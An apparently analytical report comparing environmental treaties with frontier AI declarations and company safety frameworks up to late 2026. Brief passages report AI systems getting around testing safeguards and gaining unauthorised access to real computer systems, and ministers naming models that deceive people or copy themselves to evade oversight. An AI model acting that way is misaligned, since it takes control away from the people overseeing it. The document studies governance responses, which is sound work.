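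The finance target was easier to check. Developed countries were supposed to provide developing ones with at least $20 billion a year by 2025. Those that reported gave an average of $4.4 billion a year from 2020 to 2023. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out some kinds of funding, and it stops two years before the deadline. But the final global report found that developed countries had missed the target, according to Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026). Companies that profit from genetic data can voluntarily pay into a separate fund, which had received a single contribution of $1,000 by December 2025.

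Governments carried out the first global review in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, at the convention's 17th conference (COP17). In their decision, they noted "with deep concern" that they will miss the 2030 targets unless they speed up rapidly, and urged countries to do more. They also agreed on the Yerevan Pathway, which sets no new targets but lists priorities up to 2030, including subsidies, support for developing countries and better monitoring. Governments and other funders announced nearly $2 billion in new money.

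Finance was the hardest subject. Existing donors had missed their target, and some developed countries wanted emerging economies to start contributing. The resulting compromise is voluntary. Countries that want to join the donors can "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference, as Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) explains.

The review was unlikely to put much pressure on individual governments. The global report does not rank or compare countries, and delegates had agreed beforehand that the review should be "facilitative, not punitive", according to Green Prophet's *Biodiversity Blueprint Set for 2026* (2025). The second review will take place at COP19, probably in 2030, since COP18 is due in 2028 and the conferences are normally two years apart. That would be too late to affect whether governments meet the targets.

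The biodiversity convention has kept nearly universal membership through three sets of increasingly exact targets, probably because none of the targets bound states individually. This counts against the claim that detail necessarily reduces participation. The effect of exact targets on performance is less clear. Governments missed both the vague 2010 target and most of the exact ones, so they may have behaved much as before while observers became better at measuring how far they fell short.

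### Forests and foreign aid

Malaysia, India and other developing countries resisted a forest treaty at Rio as interference in how they used their own resources. The forest principles that governments adopted instead contain no target for reducing deforestation. Deadlines for reducing forest loss came later, mostly in voluntary declarations. In 2014 governments, companies and campaign groups endorsed the New York Declaration on Forests, which aimed to halve the loss of natural forests by 2020 and end it by 2030. At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, more than 140 countries promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030.

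The world missed the 2020 goal. The rate of deforestation had fallen by only about a third from the previous decade, according to the official table reproduced in *Developing the Post-2020 Global Biodiversity Framework* (Appiott, 2020). In its 2025 assessment, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that the world had cleared an average of 10.9 million hectares of forest a year since 2015, compared with 17.6 million in the 1990s. The Forest Declaration Assessment, which research and campaign organisations publish to track the pledges, uses a different method. It put deforestation in 2024 at 8.1 million hectares, 63 per cent above the level needed that year to be on track for zero by 2030.

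Deforestation has slowed, but the pledges may not be the reason. One of the largest declines was in the Brazilian Amazon, where annual clearing fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to about 4,600 in 2012, before either declaration existed. Brazil used satellite images to direct inspectors to new clearings, fined landowners and restricted credit in the worst-affected districts. Large traders also agreed not to buy soya from newly cleared land. Clearing rose again when the government weakened enforcement, and fell after a new president restored it in 2023. Brazil's own checks and penalties seem to have had more effect there than an international deadline.

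Agenda 21's promise on aid had an exact number but no firm date. Developed countries reaffirmed a UN target, set in 1970, of giving 0.7 per cent of national income as aid. Those that had not reached it agreed to do so "as soon as possible". The United States had never accepted the target. The promise mattered to the whole plan, since the summit's secretariat estimated that carrying out Agenda 21 in developing countries would require about $125 billion a year in grants and cheap loans.

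Aid from the main donor countries was about 0.33 per cent of their income in 1992. It fell to 0.22 per cent by the end of the decade and was back at 0.33 per cent in 2024. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached 0.7 per cent that year, and several large donors have since cut their aid.

Donors had little to lose by missing this target. Poor measurement cannot explain the failure, because the OECD publishes every major donor's figures each year, using common rules. Britain made the target a legal duty in 2015, but the law only required ministers to explain any shortfall to Parliament. The government therefore did not have to repeal the law when it cut aid to 0.5 per cent of national income in 2021.

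### Why the ozone limits worked

When governments adopted the loosely worded Vienna Convention in 1985, they also passed a resolution, introduced by the United States, asking the UN Environment Programme to start talks on a binding protocol. Hecht and Tirpak call this resolution the springboard for the Montreal Protocol, which followed two years later.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the Parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Although the rules became much stricter, membership grew from about two dozen signatories to every UN member state. Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol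 controls. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

One advantage was the small number of producers. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other chemical companies in rich countries made most of the rest. Regulators could limit production at a few factories without monitoring everyone who owned a refrigerator or a spray can.

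Those companies could also expect to sell the replacements. Many substitutes were not ready in 1987, but DuPont had said the year before that it could develop some within about five years if regulation created a market for them, which the treaty then did. The cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of the protocol, not simply luck that made it possible. Still, chemists had good reason to think that replacements existed, and electronics companies found that they could clean some circuit boards with little more than soap and water.

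The protocol also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank. South Korea, which exported electrical goods and cars, joined in 1992, probably in part because its exports were at risk. The main purpose of such a rule is to make states join, so it could have been important even though members rarely had to enforce it against outsiders.

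Without the fund that governments agreed to set up in 1990, trade restrictions might have caused resentment among poorer countries. The fund pays the extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with a further $80 million if China and India joined the ozone agreement. Both had held out for financial help, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The climate convention did not specify an amount of funding.

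Finally, the rules could change quickly. At least every four years, panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence, including which uses of a chemical already have a workable substitute. The Parties can then tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, by a two-thirds vote if necessary, and the change binds every member without further ratification.

Independent measurement also helps, because it can reveal emissions that national reports miss. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one important CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used air samples from Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply within about two years.

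### Can other treaties copy Montreal?

The economist Scott Barrett, who helped design the laboratory games about thresholds, thinks climate negotiators should follow this example. In a January 2024 article for Project Syndicate, he and his co-authors argue that voluntary climate commitments have mostly proved hollow. They want governments to put less effort into conferences that need everyone's consent and more into binding agreements on particular industries. They argue that Kyoto got the incentives wrong, and that governments drew the wrong lesson from it by turning to voluntary targets.

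Their other model is the treaty behind the ballast-tank rules for oil tankers. As more countries applied those rules at their ports, ships that did not comply became less useful. More than 99 per cent of oil now travels in ships that meet the treaty's standards.

They also point to the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, a climate agreement that already works this way. It reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in many products, and includes trade limits and help for poorer countries. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, so American senators will accept a binding climate treaty in some circumstances. American manufacturers supported the amendment because they were already selling the next generation of chemicals.

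Barrett and his co-authors propose a treaty on aluminium as a next step. Producing aluminium causes about 2 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, partly because the standard process uses up blocks of carbon. Members would switch to a technology that doesn't use up carbon and would import aluminium only from one another.

The usual reply is that carbon dioxide is a much harder problem than CFCs. It comes from power stations, vehicles, heating, steelworks and millions of other sources, and a ban on trade in everything made with fossil fuels would cover almost all trade. The climate scientist Barry Brook told *Nature* in 2012 that the fundamental barrier was the cost of clean energy, and that an international process could not bring about much of the necessary change. Clean energy has become far cheaper since then, but replacing a country's power stations and vehicles is still a bigger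 job than replacing the coolant in its refrigerators.

Ozone also had an exceptionally good balance of costs and benefits. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that meeting the Montreal limits would cost the United States about $21 billion. It valued the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at more than $1 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States therefore had a reason to cut CFCs without any treaty. By the definition of depth used earlier, Montreal may have been less demanding than its strict limits suggest, at least for the United States, which pushed hardest for it.

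Barrett's proposal partly answers the objection about carbon, because an aluminium treaty would not have to deal with cars or farms. But most of the industry's emissions come from generating the electricity it uses, and a rule about carbon blocks would not cover those emissions. China also makes more than half of the world's aluminium. If it stayed out, members would have to buy elsewhere at a higher price, and Chinese producers would still have a huge market at home. Trade limits attract outsiders only when members already account for a large share of the market, so even a narrow treaty needs a few of the most important countries to join at the start.

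The ozone treaties had so many advantages that we cannot tell from one success how much each contributed. The failures are more informative. Most donors ignored the aid target, although it was exact and well monitored, because ignoring it had no consequences. The biodiversity targets were monitored less well, also had no consequences, and changed little. Penalties alone are not enough, since Canada avoided Kyoto's by leaving the protocol. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits applied to countries outside the treaty, so a government could not escape them by leaving.

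## What have governments agreed about frontier AI, and who signed?

Governments have no treaty on frontier AI. They have made political declarations, most of them at a series of summits that Britain began in 2023. The table covers the seven main texts up to November 2026. None is legally binding, and none sets a numerical goal with a deadline.

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Operational detail | Procedural detail |
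|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Yes | Yes | None | Another summit in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | None | Support for a network of institutes; next summit in France |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Names two dangerous kinds of capability, with no level for either | Proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit |
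| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60, later 64 | No | Yes | None | A list of forthcoming meetings |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | No | No | Asks for tests before release, but signatories do not promise to require them | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | No | No | Companies promise a way to shut models down; signatories promise to publish some test results | None |

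### Bletchley and Seoul

The first summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Britain published the declaration on the opening day, according to James and Suleiman's 2023 Reuters report, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. So diplomats had presumably settled the wording beforehand.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) accepts that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. Its commitment to act is much weaker than that warning. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, which leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. They also recognised that their policies might differ because of "national circumstances", much as Article 4.2 of the climate convention let industrialised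 countries cite their individual circumstances.

The declaration defines frontier AI mainly as general-purpose models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This was a sensible way to describe a fast-moving technology, but the threshold rises as models improve. The declaration contains no duties, and even if it did, a government could not use this definition to work out when one would begin.

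On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the leaders' session, has the backing of ten countries, the EU and developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The backers, which did not include China, recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on safety tests.

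The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' text at the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. That text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), mostly states general aims, such as frameworks that "foster safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystems". Its most practical passage supports the new public institutes that were starting to test AI models.

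Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state groups in obtaining chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

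China took part in the meetings but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, were also missing from the ministers' list. The other 25 Bletchley countries accepted the ministers' more specific text, as did Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed at Bletchley.

### The thresholds that ministers planned

The Seoul ministers also said they would work on *thresholds*, stated levels of capability or risk at which a duty begins. "Meaningfully assist" is too vague to be a threshold, because two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether its help was meaningful. A usable threshold might specify how much more of a dangerous laboratory procedure novices must complete with the model than with an ordinary search engine for the difference to count as severe.

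The ministers did not attempt anything like this in Seoul. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit in France. This wording left governments several ways to avoid acting. The ministers had only a plan and an ambition, the ambition was to produce proposals, and governments only had to consider them. A government could claim to have kept its promise by sending an official to one workshop, even if the workshop reached no conclusions.

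The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, used stronger language. It said countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said they would collaborate to *set* them. Governments began to describe the text as firmer than it was almost as soon as they had agreed it, as they had with the climate convention's aim for 2000.

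The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, and its final statement contained no thresholds. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories commend the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Two appeals from September 2026 show that governments had still not agreed any thresholds. A group of leaders proposed that states meet when models cross "capability thresholds", and two officials from the UN's talks on AI asked for tests against "agreed thresholds". Officials may have drafted proposals for thresholds after Seoul, but no summit adopted any.

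The Seoul ministers had also looked forward to the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety before the Paris summit, and it came out in time, in January 2025. Writing the report was easier than setting a threshold, which would have required ministers to resolve disagreements that researchers could just describe.

Scientific uncertainty was part of the difficulty, since the ministers wanted more empirical data and a threshold based on poor tests could be worse than none. But it does not explain why the next summit's text left the plan out entirely. By then Britain had changed government, the United States had a new president, and France had chosen different themes. No permanent staff had the job of reminding ministers what they had planned. The climate convention's second adequacy review never took place either, but a secretariat kept putting it on the agenda for two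 decades.

### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit statement of February 2025 lists priorities such as making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", making it sustainable, reducing market concentration and increasing coordination in international governance. The technology journalist Parmy Olson pointed out in a Taipei Times column that the 799-word text dealt more with economic opportunity than with safety. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI.

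About 60 signatories, including China, joined at first. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later counted 64, among them the Vatican and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain declined to sign.

Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the American government did not immediately give a reason. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", although the statement would not have regulated anything. Olson suspected that the real reason was growing anxiety about China, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled the best American chatbot at lower cost. This guess is somewhat inconsistent with Washington's decision a year later to sign a declaration alongside China.

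A British spokesperson complained that the Paris text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance", which resembles the European Union's later objection to the Antalya climate pact. Britain had hosted the first AI summit and co-chaired the second, and the Paris text did not build on the thresholds plan Britain had announced. Reuters also quoted a less informative explanation, that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

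Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which is also vague, so vagueness was probably not why it refused the earlier one. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers access to computing, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times, while "frontier", "risk" and "safety" never appear. Governments mostly "take note of" initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a playbook on workforce training. Taking note of an initiative does not mean adopting it. Negotiators at Copenhagen used the same phrase for an accord they could not agree on.

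Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the New Delhi Declaration was released late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people had expected, with American and Chinese support. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. By 24 February, 91 countries and organisations had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list includes Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

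The American decisions in Paris and New Delhi resemble President Bush's at Rio, where he signed one vague treaty and refused another. The administration that considered the Paris and New Delhi texts, two very general and non-binding statements on AI, accepted only the second, about a year after the first. The New Delhi text refers to "respecting national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures", and calls for policy that enables innovation. The Paris statement favoured international governance and warned about market concentration, a warning that could have sounded like criticism of American technology companies. These differences probably mattered more to Washington than either text's precision, though the administration did not publish a comparison of the two.

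### Two narrower texts in 2026

The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched the next text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), outside the summit series on 21 September. It carried the names of 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A twenty-first country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders were responding to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

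The leaders called on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Only a government or a contract can make a company's test mandatory, and the leaders did not say they would pass a law requiring one. Most of them also could not regulate the leading developers as domestic companies, because those developers are mainly American and Chinese. A country can still set conditions for models sold in its market, but this is more realistic for the EU than for Moldova or Iceland.

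Their proposal for an international body is the most ambitious idea in the seven texts. They want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The functions are fairly clear, but signatories have agreed only to look into the idea and have not named the thresholds, the inspectors or a date for starting talks.

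Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron hosted another meeting in Paris. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are the same text under different titles. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain signed it. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

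The clearest duty in the Paris Call falls on companies that develop frontier models. They promise to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", so the duty also covers unreleased models. The text does not specify how quickly a shutdown must happen, what should trigger one or who will check that the mechanisms work.

Other promises are easier to avoid. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with existing arrangements. The signatories will publish the "non-sensitive" results of their evaluations in a standard format. That format does not exist yet, and they can decide for themselves what is sensitive. They also commit to "establishing a common framework" for evaluating models and managing their risks, but set no deadline. On incidents, they see value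 in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which obliges them to do almost nothing.

Even so, the companies accepted more than any government did in New Delhi, and three of the best-known American developers signed although their own government had not. But Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which had all joined the 2023 statement on testing, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did any Chinese company. Only five of the countries behind the Call for Control at its launch signed in Paris. Germany, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission were among those that did not.

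### Did vaguer texts attract more signatures?

A reasonable ranking of the seven texts, from vaguest to most specific, is New Delhi, the Paris summit statement, the Seoul Declaration, Bletchley, the Seoul ministerial statement, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. Not counting companies, the vaguer text has more signatories in 18 of the 21 possible pairs. The three exceptions all involve the Seoul Declaration, which has only 11 signatories despite its general wording.

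This seems to support the Rio pattern well, but the Seoul Declaration also shows that the test has a flaw, because the number of signatories can depend on who attended. The Declaration came from a leaders' session with the same 11 participants as the Bletchley session on testing. The Declaration was general and the Bletchley text was more practical, but both had the same number of backers. The next day in Seoul, a more specific text drew more than twice as many signatories because more governments had sent ministers.

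The number of signatories depends heavily on who attended. The Bletchley declaration lists the countries represented at the summit as its signatories, so all of them joined. Representatives of more than 100 countries went to Paris in 2025, and the text agreed there had about 60 signatories. The vaguer Paris text therefore had more signatories in total but a smaller share of participants. The comparison of shares is rough, because some of those representatives may not have been able to sign for their governments and some of the signatories were organisations.

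Older texts on AI show the same effect. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, count 193 countries behind UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and 46 behind the OECD's 2019 principles. Neither text is binding, so the gap mostly reflects the size of each organisation's membership. UNESCO is nearly universal, while the OECD has 38 members and gathered another eight supporters.

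Following one government through several texts gives a better comparison, because its interests change less than the list of invited countries does. China's record fits the prediction fairly well. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, where the texts contained no operational detail, but did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement after taking part in the talks. Its absence from the Seoul Declaration is weaker evidence, because that text came from the smaller leaders' session.

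Neither Britain nor France has shown a steady preference for vague or specific wording. Britain joined the fairly specific Seoul ministerial statement, refused the vague Paris statement and accepted the even vaguer New Delhi declaration. It stayed out of the Call for Control at its launch but signed the more detailed Paris Call seven weeks later. France also stayed out of the Call for Control, then hosted and signed the Paris Call.

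### Subject, host and rivalry

The New Delhi declaration's subject could explain its number of signatories at least as well as its vagueness. Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so signing an agreement about catastrophic risk would mainly mean endorsing rules for others. They could benefit more directly from an agreement about affordable computing and skills, as poorer countries at Rio could from the promise of money and technology. A precise declaration that committed a specific sum might have attracted them even more, although the countries expected to pay would probably have objected.

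The host country chooses much of the subject and issues the invitations. Britain called its meeting the AI *Safety* Summit, France renamed the event the AI *Action* Summit, and India renamed it the AI *Impact* Summit. India wanted a broad gathering that would include developing countries, and general wording would have been the easiest way to get one. The size of the summit may therefore have caused the vague wording, whereas the Rio pattern assumes that vague wording attracts members.

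American policy changed between the second and third summits. Under President Biden, the United States signed both Seoul texts, including the ministerial statement with its plan for thresholds. This suggests that the United States could accept a moderately specific text, at least when the text left the work for later and the administration already favoured testing. Under President Trump, it has signed only the New Delhi declaration. Differences in American support for texts from before and after January 2025 may therefore reflect the change of government as well as the drafting.

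Rivalry between the United States and China is another explanation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart in the months before the Call for Control. Each may hesitate to accept tests or limits if it suspects that the other will not follow them. They have signed only two of the seven texts together, Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither required anything specific of them. This is consistent with vague wording letting rivals sign the same text, but also with the rivals being unable to agree on anything else, in which case the vagueness results from the conflict and removing it would not help.

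At Bletchley, the two governments agreed in writing on the danger of catastrophic harm. Both also signed the New Delhi text, which does not use the word "risk". On that narrow comparison, more countries have signed a text with less substance.

Seven texts from six occasions are not enough to separate these causes, because each occasion had a different host, subject and guest list, and often a different US administration. The ranking by vagueness is also a judgement. A reader who cares more about what signatories promise than about how clearly they describe a proposal might put the Call for Control nearer the vague end. The same countries keep appearing, so their signatures are not independent evidence. None of the texts is binding, so governments risk little by signing, and a signature is a weak guide to what they would ratify.

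The only treaty in this field is the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. Golpayegani and colleagues found that by March 2026, 18 countries and the EU had signed it but none had ratified it. The climate convention had collected fifty ratifications in about the same length of time. The Council of Europe treaty covers AI in general and is broadly worded, so excessive detail is unlikely to have held governments back.

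### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

The climate convention lasted without a binding emissions target partly because it had scheduled meetings and a staff. The AI declarations have some related procedures, but these belong to separate bodies with different members.

The first four summits were held at fairly regular intervals of six, nine and twelve months. But a summit takes place because a country offers to host it. Governments do not have to file reports between summits, and a new host can drop whatever the last one started. Governments negotiate each declaration from scratch. A government that dislikes the result can decline to sign and still attend the next summit, as the United States did after Paris.

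Technical work has been more continuous. At Seoul, the leaders attached the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) to their declaration, which led to a network of public institutes that evaluate AI models. The UK government expected members to share information about models' capabilities and risks and to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The network's mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, describes the institutes as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks and suggest solutions.

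The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". In the Paris Call, governments and companies recognise that it could help make test methods and results more comparable. That would help in setting thresholds, because a limit means little if two laboratories score the same model differently. However, the network cannot make a company hand over a model or a government act on a bad result. It resembles the climate convention's scientific committee more than its Conference of the Parties. Its members are a small group of mostly rich countries.

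The United Nations brings together more countries than the network does. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew 170 countries, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first assessment there. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-led the part of the dialogue on safe and secure AI. They write in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that scientists and diplomats were working "on separate tracks".

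They want a formal channel from the panel to the dialogue before the next session in May 2027. That channel would give the panel a role closer to the one the IPCC had in the 1990s. They also call for a common safety baseline assembled from existing texts, including the OECD principles and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul. A trust fund, like the IPCC's, would pay for poorer countries and groups to attend. None of these proposals requires a treaty. But the climate talks showed that governments can receive a scientific assessment and still disagree about what they need to do about it.

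| | Climate convention | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | Every year, under the treaty | Summits when a country offers to host; a UN dialogue with a second session due in May 2027 |
| Permanent staff | A secretariat for the treaty | None for the summits |
| National reports | Compulsory, with emission forecasts from industrialised countries | None under any of the seven texts |
| Scientific advice | A standing committee, and assessments from the IPCC | A UN panel with no formal channel into the UN dialogue, and a separate network of institutes |
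| Review of whether commitments are adequate | Two reviews with dates in the treaty | None |
| How governments add duties | Amendments and protocols | A new declaration each time, with a new list of signatories |

The lack of reporting requirements may matter most in the short run. The climate convention required even governments that hadn't promised to cut emissions to publish emission forecasts. None of the AI texts requires a government to publish which models its companies are training, what its institute found when testing them or how many serious incidents it knows about. The Paris Call comes closest by promising to publish evaluation results, but it covers only nine governments, and they can withhold whatever they consider sensitive. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a weapon would be dangerous to publish. But a government could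 still report that a model was tested and whether it passed.

The Call for Control proposes an institution that could fill several of these gaps. States would meet when models cross a capability threshold, which would usefully tie the meetings to the danger. But governments would first have to agree on the thresholds, and the ministers at Seoul planned to do that but never did. The climate negotiators could not agree on what concentration of greenhouse gases was dangerous either, but they still arranged for the Parties to meet every year.

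## What happened when AI companies had to write their own thresholds?

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to decide how much risk from a model would be too much. Ministers announced the next day that they would work on the same question, but governments have not answered it at any summit since. The companies had an easier task because each could set its own thresholds without the others' agreement, much as each government chooses its own pledge under the Paris Agreement.

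### What the companies promised in Seoul

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out the companies' voluntary promises. Most of the first signers were American, but others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The Chinese government itself joined neither the leaders' nor the ministers' text in Seoul.

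Each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable unless the company reduced it. It would also describe the company's safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If safeguards could not keep the risk low enough, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

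No government has signed anything that strict about AI, but each company decides for itself when the promise applies.

| | What the text fixes | What each company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A published safety framework | Its form and the severe risks it covers |
| Date | The February 2025 summit | When to revise the framework |
| Thresholds | Thresholds must exist, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached them | What they measure and how high they are |
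| Testing | Risk assessment before release | The tests, and whether to run them before or during training |
| Stopping | No development or release if the risk stays too high | Whether a model has reached a threshold, and whether the safeguards are enough |
| Openness | A public account of how the company carries out its promises | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |

The text contains no penalty and no inspector. Companies only have to explain how outsiders take part in checking their work, "if at all".

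The drafters tried to connect the companies' thresholds to governments by saying that companies should set them with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and in line with any relevant international agreements those governments have joined. Since governments never agreed on thresholds, the companies had none to follow.

Under another clause, companies' approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs "may evolve" because the science is still developing, as long as they explain the changes publicly. One of those paragraphs contains the promise to stop, so a company could argue that the text allows it to weaken even that promise if it publishes its reasons.

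### Who published a framework?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the duty to publish one required little of them. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon waited until the first ten days of February 2025, as the summit approached, to release theirs. Elon Musk's xAI posted a draft and said it would finish it within three months, but took about six.

The most useful count comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and first proposed policies of this kind. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks the 16 original signers and four companies that joined later.

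| | Original 16 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing practices without explaining how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published in December 2025, still put the total at 12 out of 20. So at least four of the original 16 were ten months late by then, and none had faced a penalty.

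Some of the missing frameworks matter more than others. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit and was no longer competing to build the most capable models. But Zhipu and MiniMax kept releasing strong models that anyone could download. Releasing models this way makes a framework more important, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copies.

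Anyone can see which companies failed to publish, because they had promised a specific document by a set date. The share that published is close to the share of countries that filed a new pledge in the latest round under the Paris Agreement. Both commitments only required participants to write down their own plans, and a sizeable minority still did not.

### Twelve frameworks compared

METR's 2025 comparison lists the main elements of the 12 frameworks and records whether each framework contains them. This is a low standard, since a single vague sentence may be enough to count.

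| Element | Number of frameworks | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
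| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Thresholds were the central idea of the Seoul commitments, but three of the companies that published a framework left out capability thresholds, the kind METR was looking for. This is not automatically a breach, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and release. By this measure, fewer than a third of the 20 signers had written down everything they promised.

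The thresholds also differ, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Most frameworks cover help with biological weapons, which makes comparison easier.

| Company | Who receives the help | How much help is too much |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Enough to help them "significantly" |
| OpenAI | Novices with relevant basic training | "Meaningful" help beyond the tools available in 2021 |
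| Google | Groups with low to medium resources | Enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | Experts seeking a new weapon, or less skilled people seeking a known one | "Meaningful uplift" |
| Meta | Groups at several levels of skill | Enough to "uniquely enable" an attack that could be catastrophic |

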